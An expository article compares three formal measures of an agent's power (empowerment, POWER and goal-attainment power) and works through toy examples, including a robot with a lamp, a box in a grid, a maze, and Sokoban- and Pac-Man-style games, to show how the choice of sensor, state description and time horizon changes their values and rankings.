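# How formal measures of power depend on state variables, sensors, actions and time horizon

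## What the measures compute and what must be chosen first

A formal measure of power is a number, computed from a mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings, that expresses how much the agent could bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what it later senses. POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues developed it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) to study whether highly capable AI systems would tend to seek power. Goal-attainment power is computed from the probability of reaching each goal on a list. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems use it to protect the power of the people around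 them.

Before computing such a number, someone has to write down a model that specifies which situations count as different, what the agent can do in one step, where its effects show up, how far ahead to look and, for two of the three measures, what the agent might want. These are modelling choices, and different ones can change the result, sometimes so much that the weaker of two positions comes out as the stronger.

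### A robot, a lamp and two rooms

A robot starts in a hall and presses one of four buttons at each step. Buttons 1 and 2 take it from the hall to a workshop, and buttons 3 and 4 take it to a junction. In the workshop, each button sets a lamp to a different colour (red, green, blue or white), after which the lamp keeps that colour and the robot stays in the workshop permanently. At the junction, buttons 1 and 2 lead to an east room and buttons 3 and 4 to a west room, and the robot never leaves the room it enters. Does the robot have more power in the workshop or at the junction?

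A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual way to describe such a world. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard form: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. Turner and colleagues start with a "rewardless" MDP, which has no reward function, because they want to know what an agent could do under many different rewards. The robot's world has nine states: the hall, the junction, the two end rooms, and the workshop with its lamp off or in one of four colours. It has four actions, and every transition has probability 1.

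Empowerment requires a sensor, which an MDP does not include. Klyubin and colleagues split the whole system into the agent's sensor, its actuator and everything else. The agent's action changes the rest of the system, which then produces the next sensor reading, and that reading may influence the next action. To complete this loop for the robot, we add a rule that assigns a sensor reading to every state. A camera might report both the robot's location and the colour of the lamp, while a floor sensor might report only the location.

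### Empowerment

Empowerment comes from the theory of communication. The actions are the signal sent, a later sensor reading is the signal received, and the world between them is the channel. The uncertainty about a reading Y, in bits, is its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 for a fair coin. Some uncertainty about Y may remain for someone who knows the signal X, and H(Y|X) stands for that remainder. The difference is the mutual information:

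I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

This quantity depends on how often the sender uses each signal. A robot that always presses button 1 sends nothing, however good the channel. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the most informative way of using the signals, C = max I(X;Y), where the maximum runs over all probability distributions p(x). Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment in a state s as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the reading that follows the last one:

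Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O | s)

A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, O is the sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is taken over all distributions of action sequences. The result describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. If a hundred actions all produce the same sensor reading, empowerment is zero.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that the formula reduces to counting in a world without chance. Each action sequence there has exactly one outcome, so H(O|A) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(O). Entropy is largest when all the possible readings are equally likely, which the agent can arrange through its choice of sequences. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach. Extra actions increase it only if they lead to new readings.

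With the camera, one press can produce four different readings in the workshop and two at the junction, so empowerment is 2 bits in the workshop and 1 bit at the junction. With the floor sensor, every press in the workshop produces the same reading, "workshop", so empowerment there falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Empowerment at the junction is still 1 bit, so the junction now ranks higher.

When actions have noisy outcomes, counting the reachable states no longer gives the capacity. Suppose that at the junction one press in ten takes the robot to the wrong room. Both rooms remain reachable, but capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.53, because a sensor reading no longer identifies with certainty which button the robot pressed. For noisy channels in general, researchers compute capacity with the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

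The formula also leaves some choices implicit, including how much the agent knows about its starting point. For example, a robot may be equally likely to be at either of two junctions that look alike but have opposite wiring. Computing empowerment separately for each junction gives 1 bit both times. Averaging the two wirings first gives 0, because every button then leads east or west with equal probability. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment with full knowledge of the state is never lower than empowerment computed without it.

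Another choice is whether the agent can respond to what it observes while acting. In the original, open-loop definition, the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces how later authors let observations feed back into the actions and then generalised the definition to arbitrary windows of actions and observations, both of which the analyst has to set. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but they also report an example in which it raises empowerment.

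### POWER

POWER does without a sensor and brings in goals, in the form of reward functions over states. For a reward function R, let V(s; R, γ) be the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) can collect from state s. Turner and colleagues average this best value over a distribution of reward functions, after two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s; R, γ) − R(s)]

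E is the average over reward functions drawn from the chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides out the total weight of all later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is on the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the workshop the robot picks the colour with the highest reward and collects that reward forever, so its POWER is the expected maximum of four draws, 4/5. At the junction it is the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3. A robot with no choice still scores 1/2, the average of one draw, so POWER, unlike empowerment, is not zero when there is no choice. If reward depends only on the robot's location, the four colours share one draw, and POWER in the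 workshop falls to 1/2, below that at the junction.

Turner and colleagues note that POWER is sensitive to the chosen distribution over reward functions. A distribution that rewards only a dead end gives the dead end the highest POWER. They therefore take any distribution and reshuffle which state receives which reward. If one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many reshuffled versions as it has less. This makes the choice of goals much less arbitrary, but the result still depends on how the states are listed. The workshop's options contain a copy of the junction's if the lamp's colours are listed separately, but the junction's contain a copy of the workshop's if the colours are merged. Counting each reshuffling once is a further assumption, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, since some goals may be more likely than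 others.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they consider a key aspect of power. Their goals are simple. A goal g is a set of states, and the agent attains it by entering the set. The capability C(s,g) is the discounted probability that the agent would attain g from s if it were pursuing g. It equals 1 if s already lies in the goal, 0 if the process has ended elsewhere, and otherwise γ times the expected capability one step later. The power of the agent adds these up over a goal family, the list of candidate goals:

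I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ

The sum runs over all goals in the family, and I stands for individual power, not mutual information. An agent that can choose any of k goals and be certain of attaining it has log₂ k bits of individual power, which matches the counting rule for empowerment.

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability counts. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum. The tosses have four possible outcomes, each with probability one half, and contribute 4 × (1/2)^ζ. The two sums are equal when ζ = 1, and the certain outcomes have the larger sum when ζ is greater than 1. In the 2026 paper, the requirement that reliability count in this way, together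 with several other axioms, forces ζ above 1, and the paper suggests 2. The logarithm follows from requiring that the power of independent, non-interacting games add up.

The axioms do not determine which family of goals to use. The 2026 paper requires every state to belong to some goal, so the agent has always attained at least one and its power never falls below zero. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) instead counts no goal as attained at the outset and accepts that power can then fall to minus infinity. It also allows γ = 1 over a finite window, which makes C a plain probability.

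The table uses that last convention, ζ = 2 for goal-attainment power, and one-step empowerment. Its last column covers the junction where one press in ten does not have its intended effect.

| Measure and description | Workshop | Junction | Unreliable junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, sensor reports location and colour | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Empowerment, sensor reports location only | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
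| POWER, a separate reward for each state | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| POWER, a separate reward for each location | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Goal-attainment power, one goal per final state | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.70 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, one goal per final location | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.70 bits |

In this tiny world, all three measures rank the two rooms in the same order, and all three reverse that order when the description omits the lamp. They differ in how much the noise lowers their scores. In less tidy worlds, their rankings also differ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step environments and found that the scores they compared, including empowerment and goal-attainment power, gave the same best state only about half the time.

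### What someone has to fix beforehand

| Modelling choice | Empowerment | POWER | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, actions, time step, noise | needed | needed | needed |
| Sensor | needed | none; rewards attach to states | none; goals are sets of states |
| Horizon | number of steps n | discount rate γ | discount rate γ and the states where the process ends |
| Goals | none | distribution over reward functions | goal family and exponent ζ |
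| Behaviour | none; the maximum covers every way of acting | the best policy for each reward function | a model of how the agent acts for each goal |

Empowerment can be defined without goals, but this is a limited advantage because whoever picks the sensor decides which differences count. In the robot's world, that choice had the same effect on the ranking as choosing the rewards or the goals.

POWER in its basic form assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that this is odd, because nobody has the power to win the lottery even though some policy buys the winning ticket. In their example, an agent with an astronomically large number of actions can go left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right there are three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, which no agent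 searching at random would find in any reasonable time. Standard POWER is higher on the right, but a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows is higher on the left.

### When a changed number matters

In the mildest case, a modelling choice changes only the numbers. Switching from bits to nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, multiplies every empowerment value by 0.69 and leaves every comparison unchanged. In a more serious case, the choice changes the ranking, as when replacing the camera with the floor sensor moves the junction above the workshop. The choice can also change which action an agent takes to maximise the measure. A robot in the hall that heads for the room with higher empowerment presses button 1 if it uses the camera and button 3 if it uses the floor sensor.

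Changes in ranking or recommended action matter more because people use these measures to compare and to choose. A reader learns very little from "two bits" alone. Skalse and colleagues take the same view of a related problem, recovering a reward function from data. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, but in their view this ambiguity does no harm if all of them lead to the same result in the application at hand. By that standard, a modelling choice is harmless if it changes no comparison or decision. Heitzig and Potham's AI system would use the measure to select its actions, so a changed recommendation would change what the system does to people.

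A change in the ranking of states may not change the action, because the two states that swap places may both be out of reach, or a third reachable state may rank above both. The action can also change while the ranking stays the same. Suppose the hall also has a closet, where the robot can do nothing (0 bits), and a lift that goes to the workshop or the closet with equal probability. If the workshop can only be entered by the lift, the robot must choose between a guaranteed 1 bit at the junction and the lift's uncertain outcome. With three lamp colours, the lift averages 0.79 bits, so the junction is better. With eight, it averages 1.5 bits, so the lift is better. The rooms rank in the same order in both cases. The exact values therefore matter whenever someone averages them over chance outcomes or a rule sets a fixed threshold.

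Why a measure's value changes is a separate question from how much it changes. Some changes reflect facts about the agent's body or interface. If the robot has no colour vision, it has less perceivable control in the workshop, so a lower value is correct. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) intended this in *Keep Your Options Open*. They count influence only as far as the agent's own sensors can register it, and distinguish this from the influence an all-knowing observer would detect. Their earlier experiment with a box in a grid world depends on the same distinction.

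The value can also depend on what the analyst wants to know. A robot with perfect colour vision still gets 0 bits in the workshop if the analyst is asking only how far it can control its own location. This value and the one that includes colour measure different kinds of control, so neither corrects the other. Salge and colleagues recommend restricting sensors in this way for some purposes, such as using a location sensor to make an agent concentrate on moving about.

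The remaining differences in measured power are artefacts, which no difference in the agent, its world or the question explains. Suppose a modeller lists the west room twice under two names, so that button 3 leads to one entry and button 4 to the other. The junction now has three reachable readings and a measured power of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, though the building has not changed. Heitzig and Potham raised a related concern in 2025 when they declined to make every single final state a goal, because such a family of goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". Renaming the rooms does not change measured power, provided that the rewards and goals are reassigned to the new names.

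Leaving out the lamp gives the workshop 0 bits whether the robot is colour-blind, the analyst is interested only in location, or the modeller forgot about it, so the formula cannot show which of these causes is at work. To find out, one has to look at the robot and the question being asked.

A similar dispute exists about agency itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a reference frame, including the boundary drawn between the system and its environment, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies that agency would then be a property of perspective and not an objective feature of a system. For measured power, this reply is a strong objection to artefacts but a much weaker one to dependence on the body, because a camera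 that cannot register colour is as objective as the lamp. But someone still has to draw the boundary by deciding whether the camera belongs to the robot or to the building, and with a detachable camera both answers are reasonable.

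## A box in a grid world: what the sensor reports

The robot with its camera and floor sensor is invented, but Klyubin and colleagues ran an experiment with the same contrast in the paper that introduced empowerment. They placed an agent on an unbounded square grid with a box in one cell. At each step the agent moves one cell left, right, forward or back, or stays where it is. They varied whether the agent can push the box, and whether its sensor reports the box's position as well as the agent's own. For each of the four combinations, they computed five-step empowerment at every starting cell near the box and mapped the values.

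### Four maps of one grid

Nothing in this world is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Five actions over five steps give 3,125 action sequences, but most of them end in the same places. On an empty grid the agent can finish in any cell that lies at most n moves from its start. There is one cell at distance 0, and there are 4 at distance 1, 8 at distance 2 and, in general, 4k at distance k. The total is

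1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + 2n(n + 1) = 2n² + 2n + 1

For n = 5 this gives 61 cells, or log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits, wherever the agent starts.

An agent that walks into a fixed box stays where it was, and a detour around the box adds two steps. From a cell next to the box, the agent cannot reach the box's own cell or the two farthest cells in the straight line behind it. That leaves 58 outcomes, or 5.86 bits. The box has this effect even if the agent senses only its own position, because it blocks some moves. Sensing the box as well adds no outcomes, because a box that never moves gives the same reading whatever the agent does.

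A pushable box slides one cell ahead of the agent and never blocks it, so the agent can still reach all 61 cells. If the sensor reports only the agent's position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. If the sensor also reports the box's position, each outcome is a pair of positions, and many more outcomes become distinguishable. Suppose the box is immediately to the agent's right. The agent can wait for five steps, or it can step right, step back and then wait. It finishes in the same cell both times, but in the second case the box has moved.

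The number of such pairs rises near the box, to 179 (7.48 bits) when the agent starts in a neighbouring cell and 221 (7.79 bits) when it starts in the box's own cell, which Klyubin and colleagues also allow. From the box's cell, the agent can step off on any side and step back, pushing the box in any of four directions within two steps.

| Box | Sensor reports agent and box | Sensor reports agent only |
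|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 outcomes) | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 outcomes) |
| Pushable | 5.93 to 7.79 bits (61 to 221 outcomes) | 5.93 bits everywhere (61 outcomes) |

The agent loses 0.07 bits by standing next to a fixed box, but can gain 1.86 bits by sensing a pushable one. This difference in size is hard to see in the published maps because each has its own shading scale.

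### Why only a sensed box attracts the agent

An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment will head for a pushable box if its sensor reports the box and the box is close enough to affect the empowerment values. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, all the neighbouring cells are tied and the box does not affect where the agent goes. The physics is the same in both cases, so any given sequence of moves pushes the box to the same place. As Salge and colleagues point out about the maps, the extra sensor lets the agent tell apart states that its actions could already produce, without letting it bring about any new ones.

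In the original experiment, changing the sensor breaks a tie. With a wall added, the same change can reverse which position has more empowerment. Suppose the pushable box is against a long straight wall that nothing can enter, and the agent is beside the box, also against the wall. The agent can then reach only 36 cells within five steps, compared with 61 in the open, so an agent that senses only its position has more empowerment in the open. An agent that also senses the box has 80 distinguishable outcomes at the wall, compared with 61 in the open, far from any box. Maximizing empowerment therefore favors leaving the wall with the first sensor and staying there with the second.

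### Letting evolution choose the sensor

One can also use this dependence to design sensors, by holding the world fixed and searching for the sensor that gives the most empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues did this in a companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), and extended the experiment in 2008.

A source at the centre of an unbounded grid gives off a signal that weakens with the square of the distance. The agent has the same five moves as before and takes four steps. Its sensor can have up to 20 detectors, at fixed positions within a 21-by-21 square centred on the agent, and reports only which detector picks up the strongest signal.

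An evolutionary algorithm began with five random layouts. In each generation, the five best layouts produced five offspring each by adding or deleting detectors, and the best five among parents and offspring survived. The experimenters ran the algorithm at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each time. A layout's score was its four-step empowerment minus a penalty of 0.001 per detector. Klyubin and colleagues call the size of this penalty arbitrary. A full set of 20 detectors loses only 0.02, so the penalty mainly removes detectors that add almost nothing to empowerment.

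They also ran the reverse search, fixing the sensor and evolving the actions. The sensor's 16 possible readings gave a rough bearing to the source. The agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. The table gives the best empowerment found, in bits, for six starting positions relative to the source.

| Starting position | Evolved sensor, fixed actions | Evolved actions, fixed sensor |
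|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 2.807 |

The sensors that evolved depended on where the agent started. In the 2008 version, Klyubin and colleagues moved the starting point away from the source one cell at a time. Up to a distance of 11 cells, the best detectors formed a compact blob, from which the agent could tell roughly where it was relative to the source. From 12 cells on, they formed a thin arc that indicated only the direction of the source. Arcs had also appeared in the population at shorter distances, but the blobs performed better there. Nobody had programmed the switch, so it is a good demonstration that maximising empowerment can fit a sensor to a place.

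Actions were far less constrained than sensors. Repeated runs produced quite different sets of actions with identical empowerment, and near the source four actions were enough to reach the maximum. For sensors, four of the six starting positions gave almost the same layout every time. Klyubin and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's freedom to choose what it does. A sensor has to pick up information in whatever form it takes in the environment, but an agent can make up for an odd set of actions by combining them suitably. The researchers expect real bodies to be less free, because muscles use energy and joints have limits.

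Some of the values in the table reflect limits on the search more than differences between the starting positions. The value 4.322 is log₂ 20, the most that 20 detectors can distinguish. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, so a sensor able to tell them all apart would give 5.36 bits. The tie between the starting positions (0, 0) and (10, 0) may therefore exist only because the experimenters stopped at 20 detectors. The value 4.000 is log₂ 16, the ceiling set by the fixed sensor. When the experimenters allowed longer jumps, all six positions reached 4 bits and the disadvantage of starting far away disappeared. That disadvantage would be real for an animal whose legs limited its jumps, but in the simulation it depends on a jump length that the experimenters chose.

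### The defence from embodiment

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately made the measure depend on the sensor. In the companion paper, they ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if judged by the page visible afterwards, but different results if judged by what the reader feels and sees while turning it. In a second example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, even indirectly, the patient will never know of this control.

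Because of cases like these, empowerment counts only influence that the agent itself can perceive. The idea comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can perceive and do there. On this view, empowerment describes how a body is coupled to its world. An agent that senses the box has a different body from one that does not, so it would be strange if the measure gave both the same value in the same place.

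*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* also argues that a person who goes blind or loses a leg keeps the same basic motivations, which adapt to the new situation. A universal measure of motivation should likewise use the same procedure for every body, even though its values change with the body.

This is convincing as an account of what drives an agent. The measure was meant to be something an organism could in principle compute for itself and act on. An organism cannot respond to differences it never detects, so an animal that cannot perceive the box has no use for a drive towards it. For a robot known to have no way of detecting the box, 5.93 bits is the correct value, just as 0 bits was for the colour-blind robot in the workshop.

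But the defence requires the agent to have a body that determines its sensor, and even the agent in the box experiment has none. It receives its exact position on an infinite grid, which Klyubin and colleagues assume "for the sake of simplicity". No eye or antenna provides this information. A robot with wheel counters would have to work out its position from its own movements, and one with a short-range camera would know its position only near a landmark. The sensor in the founding example is therefore a modelling choice, though a harmless one in a demonstration.

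Deciding what counts as the sensor is harder for a person. People have eyes and ears, but they also learn about the world from phones, bank statements and friends. Someone who pays for a stranger's operation and never hears how it went has changed a life, but the only change they can observe is in their bank balance. If the hospital writes to them a month later, knowing their anatomy isn't enough to decide whether the letter counts as part of their sensor. The page-turning example has the same problem. A reader can both feel their hands and see the page, so someone must still decide whether being able to use either hand makes the reader more powerful.

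A firm has no sense organs, so its sensor might be its accounts, its market research, or everything that any of its employees notices. Salge and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for AI systems that are not robots. They write that empowerment requires a clear interface between agent and world, so such systems need some substitute for a body, but they do not say how to choose one.

The agent's own sensors may also be the wrong ones for an outside auditor to use. Suppose a chemical plant discharges waste into a river and has no gauge downstream. The river is then like the pushable box that the agent cannot sense, because the plant changes it but the change adds nothing to the plant's empowerment. Installing a gauge would raise the plant's measured power, and removing it would lower that power again, even though the waste in the river stayed the same. A regulator that relied on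 this measure would reward plants for not monitoring the river. The people downstream are affected by the plant's influence on the river even when the plant cannot sense it, but the originators of empowerment deliberately set that kind of influence aside.

The auditor can instead use a separate gauge, and the result then measures how far the plant can change that gauge's reading. An auditor who counts fish will get a different number from one who measures acidity. Both numbers can be correct, but two plants can be compared only if the auditor uses the same gauge for both. Choosing the most sensitive instrument does not solve this, because extra detail can raise measured power but never lower it, and a sensor that reports everything may include a record of the agent's own past actions. The evolutionary search does not settle the choice either, because it found a best sensor only after the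 experimenters had decided how many detectors to allow, where they could be placed and how much to penalize each one.

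## A maze at several time horizons

After choosing a sensor, researchers still have to choose how far ahead to count the effects of actions. The box experiment used five steps, though nothing about the agent or the grid required that number. In the same 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent in a maze and computed its empowerment for four horizons.

The maze is a 10-by-10 grid with walls between some neighbouring cells. The agent has the same five moves and position sensor as before, and walls block it as the fixed box did. Moves are deterministic, so n-step empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach in n steps. The table gives the published empowerment ranges as numbers of reachable cells. For comparison, the last column gives the number of cells the agent could reach from the best starting point if the grid had no inner walls.

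| Horizon | Empowerment across the maze | Cells within reach | Best case without inner walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 to 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 to 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 | 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 to 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 | 59 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 to 6.41 bits | about 22 to 85 | 100 |

The lowest ten-step value matches no whole number of cells: 22 cells would give 4.46 bits and 23 would give 4.52.

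### Too short and too long

One-step empowerment depends only on how many sides of a cell are open, so it takes four values in the whole maze. A dead end scores 1 bit whether it lies beside a busy junction or at the end of a long passage. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a small room can have the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. For instance, an agent in the middle of a three-by-three room has five possible outcomes, as does an agent in the field. With two steps, the agent in the room has 9 possible outcomes and the agent in the field has 13. With five steps, they have 9 and 61.

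At ten steps, the empowerment map begins to reflect the layout of the whole maze. Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tend to have a short average distance to all other cells. This is useful because an agent can work out its empowerment from its surroundings but needs a map of the entire maze to work out the average distance. Salge and colleagues note that the relation cannot hold everywhere, since the world just past the horizon may be quite different from the part within it.

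Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, names two problems that depend on the horizon. A horizon that is too short causes "blindness". In the grid with the pushable box, empowerment over three, five or seven steps was constant wherever the box was out of reach, although some of those positions were much closer to it than others. A horizon that is too long causes "boredom". Seven steps, too few in the grid, were too many in an artificial network of 400,000 nodes, built so that a few nodes have very many links. The agent could get almost anywhere from the well-connected nodes in that time, so their empowerment values bunched together just below a ceiling.

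Empowerment in the maze also has an upper limit, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. Any two connected cells among a hundred are at most 99 steps apart, so over 100 steps the agent can reach every cell from every other, and empowerment is at this limit everywhere. At ten steps the best cell is already within 0.23 bits of it. An agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another, a general problem that Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

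The flat map is correct, since an agent with 100 steps can get anywhere in the maze. But it doesn't help an agent choose where to stand if it may have to act within ten steps.

### Three rooms now or ten later

A longer horizon mostly removes differences in the maze, but it can also reverse them. Suppose the agent can move in one step from state A to any of three rooms. From state B it can move only to a corridor, and from there, in one more step, to any of ten other rooms. Once the agent enters a room, it never leaves.

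With n = 1, the agent has three possible outcomes at A and one at B, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits at A and 0 at B. With n = 2, it still has three possible outcomes at A but has ten at B, so its empowerment stays at 1.58 bits at A and rises to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits at B.

POWER has no cut-off, but the discount rate γ has a similar effect. Let each state's reward be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and let M₃ be the largest reward among the three rooms. From A, the agent enters the best room at once and collects its reward at every later step:

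V(A) − R(A) = γM₃ + γ²M₃ + … = γM₃/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M₃. The expected maximum of k uniform draws is k/(k + 1), so POWER at A is 3/4 at every discount rate.

From B, the agent first collects the corridor's reward c, and only then the best of ten:

V(B) − R(B) = γc + γ²M₁₀/(1 − γ)

The same multiplication gives (1 − γ)c + γM₁₀. As c averages 1/2 and M₁₀ averages 10/11,

POWER(B, γ) = (1 − γ)/2 + 10γ/11 = 1/2 + 9γ/22

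This equals 3/4 when 9γ/22 = 1/4, which gives γ = 11/18 ≈ 0.61. A has more POWER below that value, and B has more above it.

The ranking by goal-attainment power also flips, but at a different discount rate. With one goal per room and ζ = 2, each room contributes γ² to the sum at A and γ⁴ at B, where the rooms are one step further away. The sums are 3γ² and 10γ⁴, which are equal at γ = √0.3 ≈ 0.55. For discount rates between 0.55 and 0.61, goal-attainment power ranks B first, while POWER ranks A first.

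| Measure | Horizon | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | n = 1 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment | n = 2 | 1.58 bits | 3.32 bits |
| POWER | γ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| POWER | γ = 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Goal-attainment power | γ = 0.5 | −0.42 bits | −0.68 bits |
| Goal-attainment power | γ = 0.9 | 1.28 bits | 2.71 bits |

The order flips at a low discount rate here, 0.61, but that rate rises with the length of the corridor, so always using a high one does not reliably avoid the problem. With k corridor states in a row, γᵏ replaces γ in the formula for B, and the order flips where γᵏ = 11/18. With ten corridor states, this happens at γ ≈ 0.95. With fifty, A still has more POWER than B at γ = 0.99. For any discount rate below 1, A has more POWER than B if the corridor is long enough.

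### What a discount rate near 1 assumes

Turner and colleagues prove some of their results for every discount rate γ, and others only for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to letting γ approach 1.

The earlier comparison, in which one state's options contain a copy of another's, belongs to the first group. But the copy must match step by step, including the states along the way. B's options contain no copy of A's, because every route from B includes a step in the corridor, and A has too few rooms for its options to contain a copy of B's. The theorem therefore does not rank the two states. Without the corridor, B's ten rooms would contain a copy of A's three, and B would rank above A at every discount rate.

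The second group includes the result that most reward functions make it optimal to move towards the larger set of potential final states. Suppose an agent at a crossroads can go to A or B, with rewards drawn as before. The best of all thirteen rooms lies beyond B with probability 10/13 (77%), and an agent that maximises average reward will go to that room however low the rewards in the corridor are. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards of A and B and picks each half the time. Raising γ slightly above 0 makes the agent more likely to choose A than B, because it can choose among three rewards on the step after A but has only one available after B.

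Average reward over an unlimited future gives no weight to any finite stretch of time. The result therefore assumes an agent that is indifferent to delay and certain to survive the journey, in a world that stays the same. A particular AI system may not meet these assumptions, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. One can also read γ as the chance of surviving each step. At γ = 0.5, the agent has an even chance of never getting past the corridor, so ranking B below A would be a sensible precaution.

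Discount rates near 1 also make POWER nearly equal across the maze, much as long horizons do for empowerment. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. In the maze, this applies to every pair of neighbouring cells with no wall between them. At γ = 0.99 such neighbours differ by at most 0.01, and as γ approaches 1 every cell approaches 100/101, the expected maximum of a hundred draws. In worlds like these, very long horizons preserve only the differences that the agent cannot undo. A and B still differ, at 3/4 and 10/11, because the agent can never leave a room.

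### Softening the cut-off

One problem with n-step empowerment is its abrupt cut-off. It counts all outcomes at step n equally and leaves out everything afterwards. Anthony gives the example of two states with the same three-step empowerment, where one leads only to dead ends and the other leads to places with even more options.

In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv describe two modifications to empowerment and test them in simple games. The first, impoverished empowerment, limits how many action sequences the agent may keep. The algorithm computes ordinary empowerment, sorts the sequences by outcome into a fixed number of groups, and keeps the sequence from each group that contributes most to empowerment. In a grid with walls, it cut 4,096 six-step sequences to four, and very often one of the four led through a doorway. The same idea makes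 longer horizons feasible. If the sequences are extended one step at a time, and only as many are kept as there are distinct reachable states, the computation grows with the number of states rather than the number of sequences.

This still leaves a hard cut-off. The second modification, soft-horizon empowerment, addresses it by splitting the future into two parts. The agent chooses a sequence of n steps, and the algorithm examines what the agent could do in m further steps. It groups sequences that lead to overlapping futures and treats each group as a strategy. From each group, it picks the sequence with the best prospects over all n + m steps.

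One test used a world inspired by Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A single box blocked a doorway, and the player had no goal. Anthony and colleagues set n = 4 and let the algorithm keep two of the 256 possible sequences. With m = 3, about 95% of the outcomes over 1,000 runs were split almost equally between two kinds. The player either pushed the box to one side of the door, which looks like what a person would do, or pushed it into the doorway.

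With m = 5, two more steps of foresight in the same room changed the recommended action from clearing the door to standing just below the untouched box, where the player could still push the box either way later. This position gave 38 reachable states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the door at once.

In a harder puzzle with three trapped boxes, the player planned 14 steps ahead with m = 5 and kept four sequences out of 268 million. Over 100 runs, it moved the boxes as far out as 14 steps allow in 81%, 43% and 69% of cases, respectively. The player could not get the box with the 43% rate through its doorway in time.

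The other test was a chase inspired by Pac-Man. Three ghosts hunted the player through a maze, and the score was the number of steps survived. With m = 0, which is standard empowerment, raising n from 1 to 4 did not help. The player counted all the states it could reach, including those in which it was trapped or dead, and did not try to avoid the ghosts. With m = 1 it survived longer, and longer still with each further increase in m. A plan with n = 3 and m = 1 extends no further into the future than one with n = 4 and m = 0, so the gain comes from considering what the agent could still do after its plan ends, not from a longer horizon alone.

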